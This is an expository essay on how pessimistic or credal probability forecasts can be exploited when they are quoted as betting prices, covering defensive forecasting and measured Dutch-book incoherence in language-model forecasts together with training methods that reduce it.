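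Löhr and colleagues' credal sets widen when there is little relevant evidence. In a driving simulation, they set the upper probability of a crash on a stretch of road from the number of times a car had crossed it. If there had been no crashes, the upper probability was 0.85 after one crossing, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. A model that reweights the recorded crossings can't produce these figures, because none of those crossings ended in a crash.

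A credal set over many classes contains more information than a system can easily report. Ten classes form 1,024 events, and 100 classes form more than 10^30, so Manchingal and colleagues compute lower probabilities only for selected events.

The classifier in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) learns from labels that are credal sets, such as "at least 70% cat". A forecast then has a range of expected losses, one for each distribution the label allows. Standard worst-case training uses only the highest. Wang and Chau's network has two output layers, one trained to minimize the highest expected loss and the other to minimize the lowest. The prediction is the set of all mixtures of the two outputs.

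With two classes and the label "at least 70% cat", the pessimistic output should settle at 0.7, the allowed probability closest to 0.5, and the optimistic output at 1, where the loss can be zero. Together they cover the whole allowed range. But keeping both ends of the range of losses doesn't always preserve the range of probabilities. If a label allowed anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the pessimistic output would settle at 0.5 and the optimistic one at either 0.3 or 0.7, which give the same loss, so the prediction would cover only half the range. Wang and Chau avoid this case by building each label from a minimum probability for its best-supported class. With three classes, though, their method still leaves out some probabilities the label allows. For "at least 70% cat", the pessimistic output splits the remaining 0.3 equally between the other two classes, and the optimistic output gives both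 of them zero. No mixture of the two gives all of the 0.3 to one class, although the label allows it.

When a program needs a single forecast, Wang and Chau use the midpoint of the two outputs. In the two-class example, the midpoint is 0.85, whereas the worst-case forecast is 0.7.

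## Pessimistic probabilities quoted as prices

A company can connect any of these outputs to a program that trades tickets, each paying 1 if a given event happens. The prices the program quotes, and whether it will both buy and sell at them, determine who can take money from it and how surely.

### One forecast, traded both ways

The simplest program takes a single distribution over a fixed list of outcomes and uses each probability as a two-sided price. Caution may have distorted these prices, but they are still probabilities, so de Finetti's theorem rules out a Dutch book. It doesn't rule out steady losses to a better-informed trader, which may matter almost as much to the program's owner. In Löhr and colleagues' example of training on the worst losses, the best forecast for an event with a true probability of 0.8 is about 0.61. A trader who buys at 0.61 gains 0.39 four times out of five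 and loses 0.61 the other time, for an average gain of 0.19 per ticket. Over 100 independent events, the trader expects to gain 19 and loses money only if 60 or fewer of the events happen, which is about five standard deviations below the expected 80.

If the true probability is 0.61, the same trader makes nothing on average. But the trader can profit without estimating the true probability of each event. In this example, every true probability from 0.61 to 1 leads to a forecast of 0.61, given unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Anyone who knows the training objective can therefore infer that a ticket offered at 0.61 is worth at least that much on average. They can buy all such tickets and sell all those priced at 0.39. Limited data adds errors in both directions, which makes this strategy less reliable.

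### Buying prices used for selling

Quoting a separate worst-case probability for each outcome is more dangerous. Suppose an ordinary forecast gives two outcomes a probability of 0.5 each, and the credal set lets neither probability exceed 1/0.8 times that value (a tail fraction of τ = 0.8). Each outcome then has an upper probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a lower probability of 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. The program trades tickets that each pay 1 if their outcome occurs. If it sells at its lower probabilities, an opponent buys both tickets for 0.75 and collects 1. If it buys at its upper probabilities, the opponent sells it both for 1.25 and pays out 1. In both cases the program loses 0.25, whichever outcome occurs.

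The loss grows with the number of outcomes. For n outcomes that each have a probability of at least 1 − τ under the ordinary forecast, the lower probabilities fall short of 1 by

(n − 1)(1 − τ)/τ

With ten equally likely outcomes, even a mild τ of 0.95 gives each outcome a lower probability of about 0.053. If the predictor sells tickets at these prices, each paying 1 if its outcome occurs, an opponent can buy all ten for about 0.53 and collect 1.

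The same numbers are safe as buying prices. A program that pays at most 0.375 for each of the two tickets spends at most 0.75 on a pair that returns 1. More generally, lower probabilities of this kind are coherent in Walley's sense, so no set of purchases at these prices can lose money in every state. The mistake is to sell at a price calculated for buying, which is easy to do if a database labels the figure only "probability".

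Rescaling the lower probabilities to add up to 1 is a poor fix. For the earlier forecast of 0.2 for rain, 0.3 for cloud and 0.5 for sun, the lower probabilities were 0, 0.125 and 0.375. Dividing them by their total gives 0, 0.25 and 0.75. These prices avoid a Dutch book, but the program now gives away rain tickets, and its probability for sun is 0.75, higher than the 0.5 in the ordinary forecast.

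### The same event on two lists

Two forecasts can each avoid a Dutch book but together guarantee a trader a profit. Suppose a credal set contains every distribution, so that the worst-case forecast under the logarithmic score is uniform. Class 1 then gets a price of 1/3 if the program lists three classes, but 1/2 if it lists only "class 1" and "not class 1". A trader who buys a ticket on class 1 at 1/3 and sells it at 1/2 keeps 1/6 whichever class occurs.

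This is an old problem with giving equal probabilities to possibilities one knows nothing about. Martin traces the practice to Bayes and Laplace, and notes that John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference and criticized it.

The problem arises even without complete ignorance. With τ = 0.8, the three-way weather forecast gives rain an upper probability of 0.25, and the distribution closest to uniform is 0.25 for rain and 0.375 each for cloud and sun. If the program lists only "sun" and "no sun", the same credal set allows any probability of sun from 0.375 to 0.625, and the worst-case forecast is 0.5. The opponent buys sun at 0.375 and sells it at 0.5. Both prices are correctly calculated, and each is the best hedge for its own question, because the most unpredictable distribution over three outcomes gives sun a different probability from the most unpredictable distribution over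 two.

Any two separately trained models may disagree about an event, and a trader can profit from the gap. With worst-case forecasts, though, the trader can predict the direction of the gap from the two lists. More data won't close the gap if τ stays fixed, but it will if the credal set narrows as evidence accumulates. In the method of Löhr and colleagues, for example, the allowed distance from the local estimate is inversely proportional to the amount of relevant evidence. If two companies each run one of the models, neither suffers a sure loss on its own trades, but a company that runs both does.

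### Prices recomputed after news

A program that computes a new worst-case forecast after each piece of news can contradict its own earlier prices. In the earlier example with a 0.4 chance of cloud, the worst-case forecast prices rain and sun at 0.3 each. If news then rules out sun, the program reprices rain at 0.5, whereas conditioning would give 0.43.

A trader who knows the program's rule can make a sure profit from this. They buy a rain ticket for 0.3 and sell 3/7 of a "not sunny" ticket, also for 0.3. If the day is sunny, both are worthless. Otherwise the trader owes 0.43 but can sell the rain ticket back for 0.5, a gain of about 0.07. If the trader also buys about 0.07 of a sun ticket, they make 0.05 in both cases.

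That strategy needs a price on the news, here a "not sunny" ticket. Often the news concerns something the program never priced, such as how heavily someone has loaded a die. Shimony's *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973) examines this kind of news while criticizing the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who recommended always adopting the maximum-entropy distribution that fits the known facts. Under the logarithmic score, that distribution is also the worst-case forecast.

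Someone who knows only that a die has six faces gives each a probability of 1/6, for an expected roll of 3.5. Suppose they then learn the die's true long-run average. The distribution of greatest entropy with that average gives face x the probability

e^(βx)/Z(β)

where the number β makes the average come out right and Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the average is 4.5, the probabilities run from about 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six.

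By the law of iterated expectations, today's probability for each face should be the average of the possible later ones, weighted by the chance of each announcement. Shimony proves that no weights achieve this, apart from certainty that the average is 3.5. For any weights over β, the weighted average of e^(βx)/Z(β) would have to equal 1/6 at all six faces x. But unless β is certain to be zero, this average curves upward everywhere as a function of x, so it can take the same value at no more than two points.

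Art Hobson, who defended Jaynes, accepted this certainty but held that even a prediction that is certain relative to the data can fail when the data leave out something important. Shimony replied that the die's center of mass could be almost anywhere inside it, and that nearly every position away from the middle favors some face. He argued that an approach meant to reflect ignorance shouldn't assign all those positions a probability of zero. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pursued the same line of criticism in 1987.

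A trader who knows that the program's forecasts break the law of iterated expectations doesn't yet know what to buy, since the price of a six may rise or fall. The trader needs an event whose price always moves the same way. *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods* (Gaifman and Vasudevan, 2012) studies events whose probability falls after any announcement that changes the forecast. For the die, "three or four" is such an event. Its price is 0.33 today and 0.28 if the announced average is 2.5 or 4.5, and it falls for every average other than 3.5. The trader sells the program a ticket on this event today and buys it back after the announcement. The program can't gain, and it loses unless the average is 3.5.

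Gaifman and Vasudevan also prove that some cases contain no such event. In one, three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 4, so their average under equal probabilities is 7/3. No smaller group of outcomes has that average, so no event's price always falls. Gaifman and Vasudevan regard this as a much milder fault. But a program that trades in fractions of tickets still loses to a trader who buys 2/3 of a ticket on the outcome worth 1 and 1/3 of a ticket on the outcome worth 4, and sells one ticket on the outcome worth 2. This bundle costs nothing today. After an announcement it is worth about 0.02 if the average is 2 and 0.05 if the average is 3. Its value is positive for every average except 7/3, because of the same upward curve that Shimony used.

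In general, with finitely many possible announcements, a trader can guarantee a profit exactly when today's list of prices isn't a weighted average of the possible later lists. This follows from the geometry behind de Finetti's theorem. If one of the announcements would leave the prices unchanged, the trader can't guarantee a profit, but may be able to trade in a way that never loses and sometimes wins.

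A trader who chooses which facts to publish can even choose which way a price moves. Suppose a bag holds apples and pears, some expensive and some cheap, and the program gives all four kinds the same probability, so an apple ticket costs 0.5. If the trader publishes the fact that 90% of the apples are expensive, the program's new maximum-entropy distribution lowers the ticket's price to 0.41. Any share other than half would also lower it, and publishing such a share for pears would raise it. In both cases the program moves probability away from the fruit whose price has become easier to predict, although the published fact gives no information about how many apples there are.

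Some philosophers reject arguments of this kind because they think rationality constrains beliefs only at a single time. Gaifman and Vasudevan answer that a person with an updating rule should give a reason for departing from it. The objection matters less for a trading program, because it will follow the updating rule in its code.

### Quoting a spread

The most direct defense is to buy only at the lower probability and sell only at the upper one. By Walley's theorem, this rules out a Dutch book. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2020) describes the same policy for a forecaster who believes only that a probability lies within c of some number μ, and who should therefore buy at μ − c and sell at μ + c. The defense still works after new information arrives if the program updates every distribution in the set and judges each trade separately, as the conservative trading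 rule did.

A program that quotes pessimistic probabilities as prices misses some profitable trades. In the driving simulation by Löhr and colleagues, the upper probability of a crash on a road with no recorded crashes fell to 0.21 after eight crossings and 0.09 after twenty. Suppose the true chance is 0.05 and a driver would pay up to 0.15 for a ticket that pays 1 after a crash. After eight crossings, a program that sells at the upper probability charges too much for this driver to buy. After twenty, it sells the ticket for 0.09 and earns 0.04 on average, and the driver pays less than they were willing to.

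A spread can be narrower if it covers only the direction in which the price can be wrong. The program that priced an event at 0.61 could protect itself from a trader who knows the true probability is 0.8 by buying at 0.42 and selling at 0.80. But if 0.61 can only be an understatement, the program can buy at 0.61 and not sell. It can likewise sell, but not buy, at 0.39. Prices between 0.39 and 0.61 are accurate in that example, so the program can both buy and sell at them. This lets it make many more trades than it could with a wide spread around every price.

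A spread doesn't protect against average losses if the true probability falls outside it, so choosing its width is a statistical problem. Martin reviews methods that use data to produce probability ranges with guaranteed error rates over repeated samples, even when the samples are small. These guarantees assume that the statistical model is correct, or at least that the data resemble future cases in some specified way. Worst-case training is usually meant for situations where those assumptions are in doubt.

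### Deriving every price from one distribution

To buy and sell each bet at a single price, a program can list outcomes in the finest detail it will need, choose one probability distribution over them, and add their probabilities to price every other bet. If class 1 has probability 1/3, a bet on it always costs 1/3 and a bet on "not class 1" always costs 2/3. To keep its prices consistent when new information arrives, the program conditions this distribution on that information instead of computing a new worst-case forecast.

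Doing so weakens the worst-case guarantee, though perhaps only a little. After learning that it won't be sunny, the program would price rain at 0.43 instead of the best hedge of 0.5, which raises its highest expected logarithmic penalty from 0.69 to 0.70. The more serious problem is that no single distribution can be pessimistic about every event. If it understates the chance of rain, it overstates the chance of no rain, and a trader can buy whichever side is underpriced.

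For the die, the distribution must also cover the averages someone might announce. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to averages of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and would adopt the maximum-entropy distribution for whichever is true. It must then price "three or four" at about 0.30 today, not 0.33. These prices are consistent, but they no longer come from a worst-case calculation, and someone had to decide that the three averages were equally likely.

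Nobody can list everything in advance. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no single distribution can supply all probabilities. Gaifman and Vasudevan explain that one can use the definition of any distribution proposed for this role to construct a hypothesis that it handles badly. In practice, the number of combinations becomes a problem much sooner, as it does when a computer runs Walley's test.

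### Letting the bettors correct the prices

A program can also set its price based on how a trader would respond to it. Suppose a trader states in advance how many tickets, s(p), they would buy at each price p, with negative numbers for sales. If s(1) is zero or more, the program quotes 1, and the trader can't gain by buying at that price. If s(0) is zero or less, it quotes 0, and the trader can't gain by selling. Otherwise, the trader would buy at 0 and sell at 1. If s is continuous, it equals zero at some price in between, and the program quotes that price, at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

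*Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with the first version of this result, from 2004. The program sets prices so that the trader's capital never increases, whatever the trader does and whatever happens. For instance, a trader who knows that an event has probability 0.8 might offer to buy 10(0.8 − p) tickets at price p. The program then quotes 0.8, so the price reflects the trader's knowledge but the trader earns nothing. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer made this into a general method of forecasting. A statistician writes down a continuous betting strategy that would expose some flaw in the forecasts, and the method produces forecasts that the strategy can't beat.

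Real traders don't announce their plans, but the program can protect itself against a whole family of them by correcting its past errors. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, survey the techniques. The program describes each situation x and price p by a list of features Φ(x, p). Before each round it adds up its past errors y − p, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. It gives each error a weight that depends on how well the features of that round match those of the new situation at the new price. It then puts this total in place of s(p) and searches for a price as before. After T rounds,

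length of the average of (y − p)Φ(x, p) ≤ M/√T

where M is the greatest length that the list of features can have. A trader whose stake is a weighted sum of the features can therefore make an average profit of at most M/√T times the length of their list of weights. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an enemy chooses after seeing the forecasts. That makes the method attractive where a model faces conditions unlike its training data.

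A trader who buys one ticket every round corresponds to a single feature that always equals 1. Their total profit after 10,000 rounds is at most 100, but they would expect to make 1,900 over the same number of rounds from a program stuck at 0.61 when the true probability is 0.8.

Perdomo and Recht show, however, that with only that one feature, the method amounts to forecasting whatever happened last time. If it rains on 80% of days, independently of other days, the program quotes 1 after a rainy day and 0 after a dry one. It loses almost nothing to a trader who always buys. But a trader who sells at 1 and buys at 0 makes an average of 0.2 on days that follow rain and 0.8 on days that follow dry weather. That averages 0.32 a day overall, more than the 0.19 that the pessimistic forecast lost. To guard against such traders, the features must also depend on the price. With suitable features,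 the method yields several kinds of calibration.

If the bettor's stakes don't change continuously with the price, there may be no price at which it won't trade. The machine that always did the opposite of what a Bayesian agent expected bought tickets at any price below 0.5 and sold them at any price from 0.5 up, so it traded at every price. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that picking the price at random can handle bettors whose stakes jump in this way. Suppose the program tosses a coin to quote either 0.49 or 0.51. The machine buys at the first price and sells at the second, so whether or not the event happens, one side of the coin gains it 0.51 and the other loses it 0.49. Its average profit is 0.01, and closer prices would make it smaller. But this works only if the outcome can't depend on the toss, because a machine that could see the quoted price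 before printing the next bit would gain 0.51 every round.

All these methods need outcomes often enough to reveal errors, so they suit daily weather much better than a disaster that might happen once a century. They also remove the caution that worst-case training added. A forecast of 0.61 for something that keeps happening 80% of the time will move toward 0.8, which improves trading results but may not suit someone who wanted a forecast that held up under less favorable conditions.

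### A forecaster that backs its probabilities with bets

Zhao and Ermon use betting to protect people who rely on a forecast. In their example, Alice gains $10 from a medical product if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so her expected gain is $4, but she can't tell whether 50% is right in her case. She therefore bets against the product, paying the forecaster $6 if it works and receiving $6 if it fails, so she ends up with $4 either way.

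In general the user chooses a stake b, positive or negative and no larger than a fixed cap, and the forecaster pays

b(y − μ) − |b|c

where μ is the forecast and c is half the width of the spread. If users set b to the difference between their loss when the event happens and their loss when it doesn't, their expected result lies in the range the forecaster announced, even if the forecast is wrong.

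The forecaster then carries the risk. If the product has a 10% chance of working for Alice, the forecaster loses an average of $4.80 on the bet. Someone who knows that it will fail can bet just to collect the $6. To protect itself from such bettors, the forecaster widens its spread after losses and narrows it after gains. Zhao and Ermon prove that its average betting result then tends to zero, whatever the users do and whatever the outcomes are. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on the average loss is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of bets, so making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many bets.

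The spread is unnecessary if every user wants to insure against the same outcome. Nobody is better off when a flight is late, so an airline that sells delay insurance faces bets in only one direction and can protect itself by adjusting μ alone. Zhao and Ermon simulated such an airline using flight records from 2015. Some of the simulated passengers chose by their worst case, as a maxmin chooser would, and bought insurance. The airline's revenue and the combined benefit to airline and passengers both rose, because insured passengers no longer avoided flights that were worth taking. This result depends on how Zhao and Ermon modeled the passengers, and real travelers may behave differently.

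A robust predictor could use this scheme, but the scheme applies the same correction to the spread on every forecast. If informed traders keep buying the events the predictor prices at 0.61, the spread widens on its accurate forecasts too. The guarantee also covers only the forecaster's average over all bets, so it may recover its losses to informed traders from users like Alice, who pay the spread because they are less informed.

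## Measured Dutch books against language models

Nobody can make a Dutch book against a program that takes every price from one probability distribution. But people usually ask language models for forecasts one question at a time, often in separate conversations, so the probability a model gives for rain and the probability it gives elsewhere for no rain may not sum to one. Several researchers have treated such answers as prices at which the model would either buy or sell a bet, and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee.

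### Checking one rule at a time

We can't score a forecast about 2028 until then, but we can already check whether it is consistent with the same model's other forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) devised ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. The probability of "P and Q" should also equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P.

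They measure a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee in a market with logarithmic payoffs. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The trader moves the first price to about 0.45 and the second to about 0.55, and gains about 0.01 whatever happens. If the model's two answers are p and q, the guaranteed profit is

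−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

which is zero when p + q = 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of about 0.06, because mistakes near 0 and 1 cost more in this market.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, which is the profit from answers of 0.5 and 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from prediction markets and 56% of the checks that reworded a question. Forecasters with more violations tended to have worse Brier scores. The overall correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure, and it reached 0.92 for the check on conditional probabilities. For negation it was 0.60 on the market questions but −0.36 on questions based on news articles, so a single check can be a poor guide to accuracy.

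They also tried to repair the forecasts with a program that queries a model on related questions, uses arbitrage between the answers to correct them, and reports the corrected probability. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Consistency on a few rules is also easy to fake, since a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks.

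### The largest guaranteed profit

A set of answers can pass each of these checks separately and still allow a Dutch book that combines several rules. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar look for the best Dutch book against a whole set of answers at once. Let p_i be the model's probability for event E_i, and let I_i(ω) be 1 if E_i happens in state ω and 0 otherwise. The trader buys b_i tickets on E_i, with negative numbers for sales. To keep the profit finite, they cap the total number of tickets at 1. Their measure of incoherence is

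max over b with Σ|b_i| ≤ 1 of min over states ω of Σ b_i [I_i(ω) − p_i]

Like Walley's test, this can be run as a linear program.

In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the two ranges for about 0.261 in total and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for about 0.272. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 0.011.

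The same number measures how far the answers are from coherence. Under any distribution P, the trader's expected profit is Σ b_i [P(E_i) − p_i]. With a total stake of 1, the trader can do no better than to put everything on the event where P(E_i) and p_i differ most, so the highest expected profit is the largest difference. The lowest profit in any state is also the lowest expected profit under any distribution, and by the minimax theorem the result is the same whether the bets or the distribution come first. The guaranteed profit is therefore

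min over distributions P of max over i of |P(E_i) − p_i|

In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them consistent, and no set of smaller changes would.

*Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) proved a version of this result that also covers one-sided prices. The distance is then the largest amount by which the agent must lower a buying price or raise a selling price. The agent who pays 0.6 for a rain ticket and 0.5 for a no-rain ticket loses 0.1 on two tickets, or 0.05 per ticket. Lowering both prices by 0.05 removes the loss.

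Other caps on the stakes give other measures. If the trader may bet up to 1 on each event separately, the guaranteed profit equals the total of the changes needed, here 0.1. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane also considered capping only what the bookmaker could lose. Under that cap, someone who pays 1 each for tickets on an event and on its negation has an infinite score, because a bookmaker who sells both can't lose on either.

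### Fifteen models forecast stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days (a stock on a particular date) from the second half of 2025. Each prompt gave the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not its name. The next day's return could fall in one of four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. Each question went to a fresh session, as if it came from a different user. With all the variations described below, the study collected 365,100 forecasts, about 95% from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

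That model was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005, since the model had to give four decimal places. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.199. By the distance result, making its 14 answers coherent on a typical stock-day would mean changing at least one of them by about 0.2.

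Accuracy varied much less than coherence. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while the profit from betting against the most incoherent model was almost 100 times the profit from betting against the most coherent one. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures. But a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

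Questions that link several events made GPT-OSS-120B easier to exploit. For pairs of stocks, adding questions about both returns at once raised the trader's average profit by 0.0024. Some increase is unsurprising, because a trader with more tickets to choose from can never do worse. But Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were related. In one kind of set, the four joint events together made up a single event about one stock, while in the other they were spread over different single events. The closely linked sets gave a profit about 0.001 higher for two stocks, and 0.002 higher in a similar test with two days.

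The wording of the prompt had larger effects. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and most of the seven notes they tried made the answers significantly less coherent. Incoherence rose most when the person mentioned a gut feeling of about 70% or said they felt optimistic. Irrelevant details could raise incoherence tenfold. Naming the company or adding a news headline, which might seem useful, also raised the profit.

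Anchoring could explain part of this. If a mention of 70% moves one answer from 0.4 to 0.45 and its complement from 0.6 to 0.62, the two add up to 1.07. But telling the model that the person had drunk coffee that morning also increased incoherence, and that note contains no number to anchor on.

Randomness isn't the main cause of the profit. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B the same question five times, 95% of its answers were the same every time, and averaging the five reduced the profit only modestly. The prompt experiments used only this model, and all the questions concerned stock returns, so results may differ for other models and subjects.

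### One conversation or many

Asking for all 14 probabilities in one query reduced GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost to rounding error. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but asking about two less closely related events together made the answers worse.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with questions about politics, technology and films. They gave three models 30 groups of related questions, such as whether a film's review score would reach one level or another. When they asked each question in a separate chat, a Dutch book was possible in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group out of 30 for the smaller Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic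 rules of probability but do not keep a common set of beliefs across separate chats.

The same problem affects systems that divide a question among several models. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, describes four specialist models that each covered one sector and estimated the chance that 2026's largest public offering by a US AI startup would come from it. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no specialist had that information, and their probabilities added up to 2.50. A trader who sold the system one ticket on each sector would collect 2.50 and pay out 1, for a profit of 1.50, or 0.375 per ticket.

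Making each model coherent separately doesn't remove conflicts between models. Kotawala tested 1,876 sets of related questions and found that, even after correcting each model's own answers, 33% to 94% of the combined sets were incoherent, depending on how the questions were related. Averaging works if every corrected model answers every question, since an average of coherent forecasts is coherent, but with four models it takes four times as many queries. Moving the combined answers to the nearest coherent set takes fewer queries. It requires someone to list the logical relations between the questions, which is easy for four sectors but harder when users may ask anything.

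### One claim, two writing styles

Part of the problem may come from the training objective. Language models generally learn by maximum likelihood (*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, 2019), which means minimizing the logarithmic score on samples of text. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) proves that even a model that minimizes this score perfectly can give different prices for the same claim.

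Suppose half the text on some topic comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a formal text has an 80% chance of coming from the first author, so a perfect model gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in formal language and 0.2 in informal language. A trader who sells the model a ticket on the claim at 0.8 and buys one back at 0.2 makes 0.6 whether or not the claim is true. If the authors use their preferred styles with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the profit is ρ for each pair of tickets, or ρ/2 per unit staked, and more data or a larger model won't reduce it.

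One could object that the model should use style to predict what a text will say, because style is evidence about who wrote it. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but points out that a user's choice of language or format is no evidence about the claim itself. The logarithmic score is proper, so it rewards the correct probability that a text will assert the claim, not the probability that the claim is true. The theorem covers a model that imitates its training text perfectly, and later training to answer questions might narrow the gap.

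### Limiting the trader

Testing whether a list of probabilities is fully coherent is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast on every long list. Dragonevskiy therefore limits the trader to bets on at most k claims that some rule of inference connects. With k = 2, the trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on two versions of one claim. With k = 3, the trader can also use rules such as "if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C". The test is fast for a fixed k, but a model can pass it without being fully coherent. For example, if exactly one of three outcomes must happen and a model gives each a probability of 0.5, no bet on just two of them guarantees a profit. But a trader who sells the model a ticket on each of the three outcomes collects 1.5 and pays out 1.

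In the first experiment, Dragonevskiy measured four small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and decided beforehand to drop the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for all of them. The highest median was 0.024 and two were almost zero, so the models were close to coherent when all the questions had the same format.

A trader could make an average of 0.15 per unit staked against the smallest model by exploiting differences between its answers to yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. The figure was 0.02 for a model with 3 billion parameters but 0.06 for one with 7 billion, so consistency didn't steadily improve with size. The largest model was nearly consistent about capital cities. On the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, however, a trader's median profit against it on negation and rewording bets was between 0.43 and 0.48. The maximum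 for a pair of bets is 0.5, so on these questions the model often gave contradictory answers probabilities near 1.

These format comparisons came after the planned test failed, so they are suggestive evidence for the theorem at best. The low scores within a format are also less impressive because the larger models of the same family gave almost every claim a probability near 0 or 1, and such probabilities can satisfy many of these rules even when they are inaccurate.

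### Training against the trader

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes adding the Dutch-book profit to a model's training loss. Calculating this penalty doesn't require knowing which events happened, so it can use invented questions or forecasts about the distant future. It is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. Andrews stresses that the penalty can only supplement other training, since a coherent model may have absurd beliefs.

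Dragonevskiy trained a language model in two groups of runs. One group was trained only to judge statements of known fact. The other was also penalized by the profit of the best trader limited to pairs of claims. The median profit on bets about a claim and its negation was 0.237 before training, 0.331 after training on facts alone, and 0.003 after training with the penalty. But two of the four penalized runs had collapsed and did no better than chance on simple chains of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model either gave every claim a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but were unrelated to the truth.

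The repair added a Brier penalty on those claims in the bets whose truth was known, and gave the trader's profit a smaller weight. The results below are from ten runs with each method.

| | Facts only | Facts, trader and Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Median profit, claim and negation | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 83.2% | 84.8% |

Eight of the ten repaired runs met the standard for stability. The model also became more coherent on "taller than" rules, which the trader had never used.

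The Brier penalty alone lowered the profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118 but did not reduce the differences between formats, so the trader was responsible for the improvement between formats. With a second family of models, the full method roughly halved the profit between formats. On the 7-billion-parameter model, one of four runs still collapsed, though a few later runs with different weights didn't. In a further experiment, the trader had to learn which bets were sound, and the share of its stakes on sound bets rose from about 50% to 75%.

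Another option, which takes less computation, is to leave the model unchanged and move its answers to the nearest coherent set. This always lowers the total Brier score. For example, if a model gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 0.6, the total penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever is true, and changing both to 0.5 lowers it to 0.50. But the guarantee applies only to the total, not to each answer, and a lower Brier score doesn't always mean more correct answers. When Dragonevskiy tried this without any training, the model's accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on the negation bets but fell by 3.3 points on bets that paired two wordings of the same claim. A similar problem may explain why Paleka and colleagues' corrected forecasts weren't reliably more accurate, since their program corrects several answers but reports only one.

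Training for accuracy or calibration doesn't reliably produce coherence either. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on the outcomes of real events reduced a model's violations of the 2024 consistency checks by 15% overall, but increased violations of the negation check by 46%. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models gave logically easier questions lower confidence 31% of the time, and that common calibration fixes left such violations unchanged.

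### Cautious answers and the same test

The two-sided measure would wrongly give a poor score to a model that reported lower probabilities, which are safe as buying prices but not as selling prices. The maxmin chooser's lower probabilities of 0.25 each for red and black in the unknown urn would score 0.25, worse than Mistral Small 3.2's average. A training penalty based on two-sided prices would therefore push such a model toward a single probability. De Bona and Finger's version avoids this because it gives an interval from 0.25 to 0.75 a score of zero.

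Besides de Finetti's theorem, Andrews's proposal uses Afriat's theorem about choices, which gives the conditions under which purchases at various prices and budgets are consistent with maximizing some utility function. Roughly, if a model picks basket A when it could have afforded B, it shouldn't later pick B when A is cheaper. A third theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, gives the corresponding test for expected utility with a single probability distribution. Under that test, ambiguity aversion would be an error, although Andrews notes that some people may want it in a system that faces real uncertainty. A weaker test could allow maxmin expected utility. The choice of test already matters in practice, since language models showed ambiguity aversion when the odds were unknown in work by Tak and colleagues that Andrews cites.

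### The missing comparison

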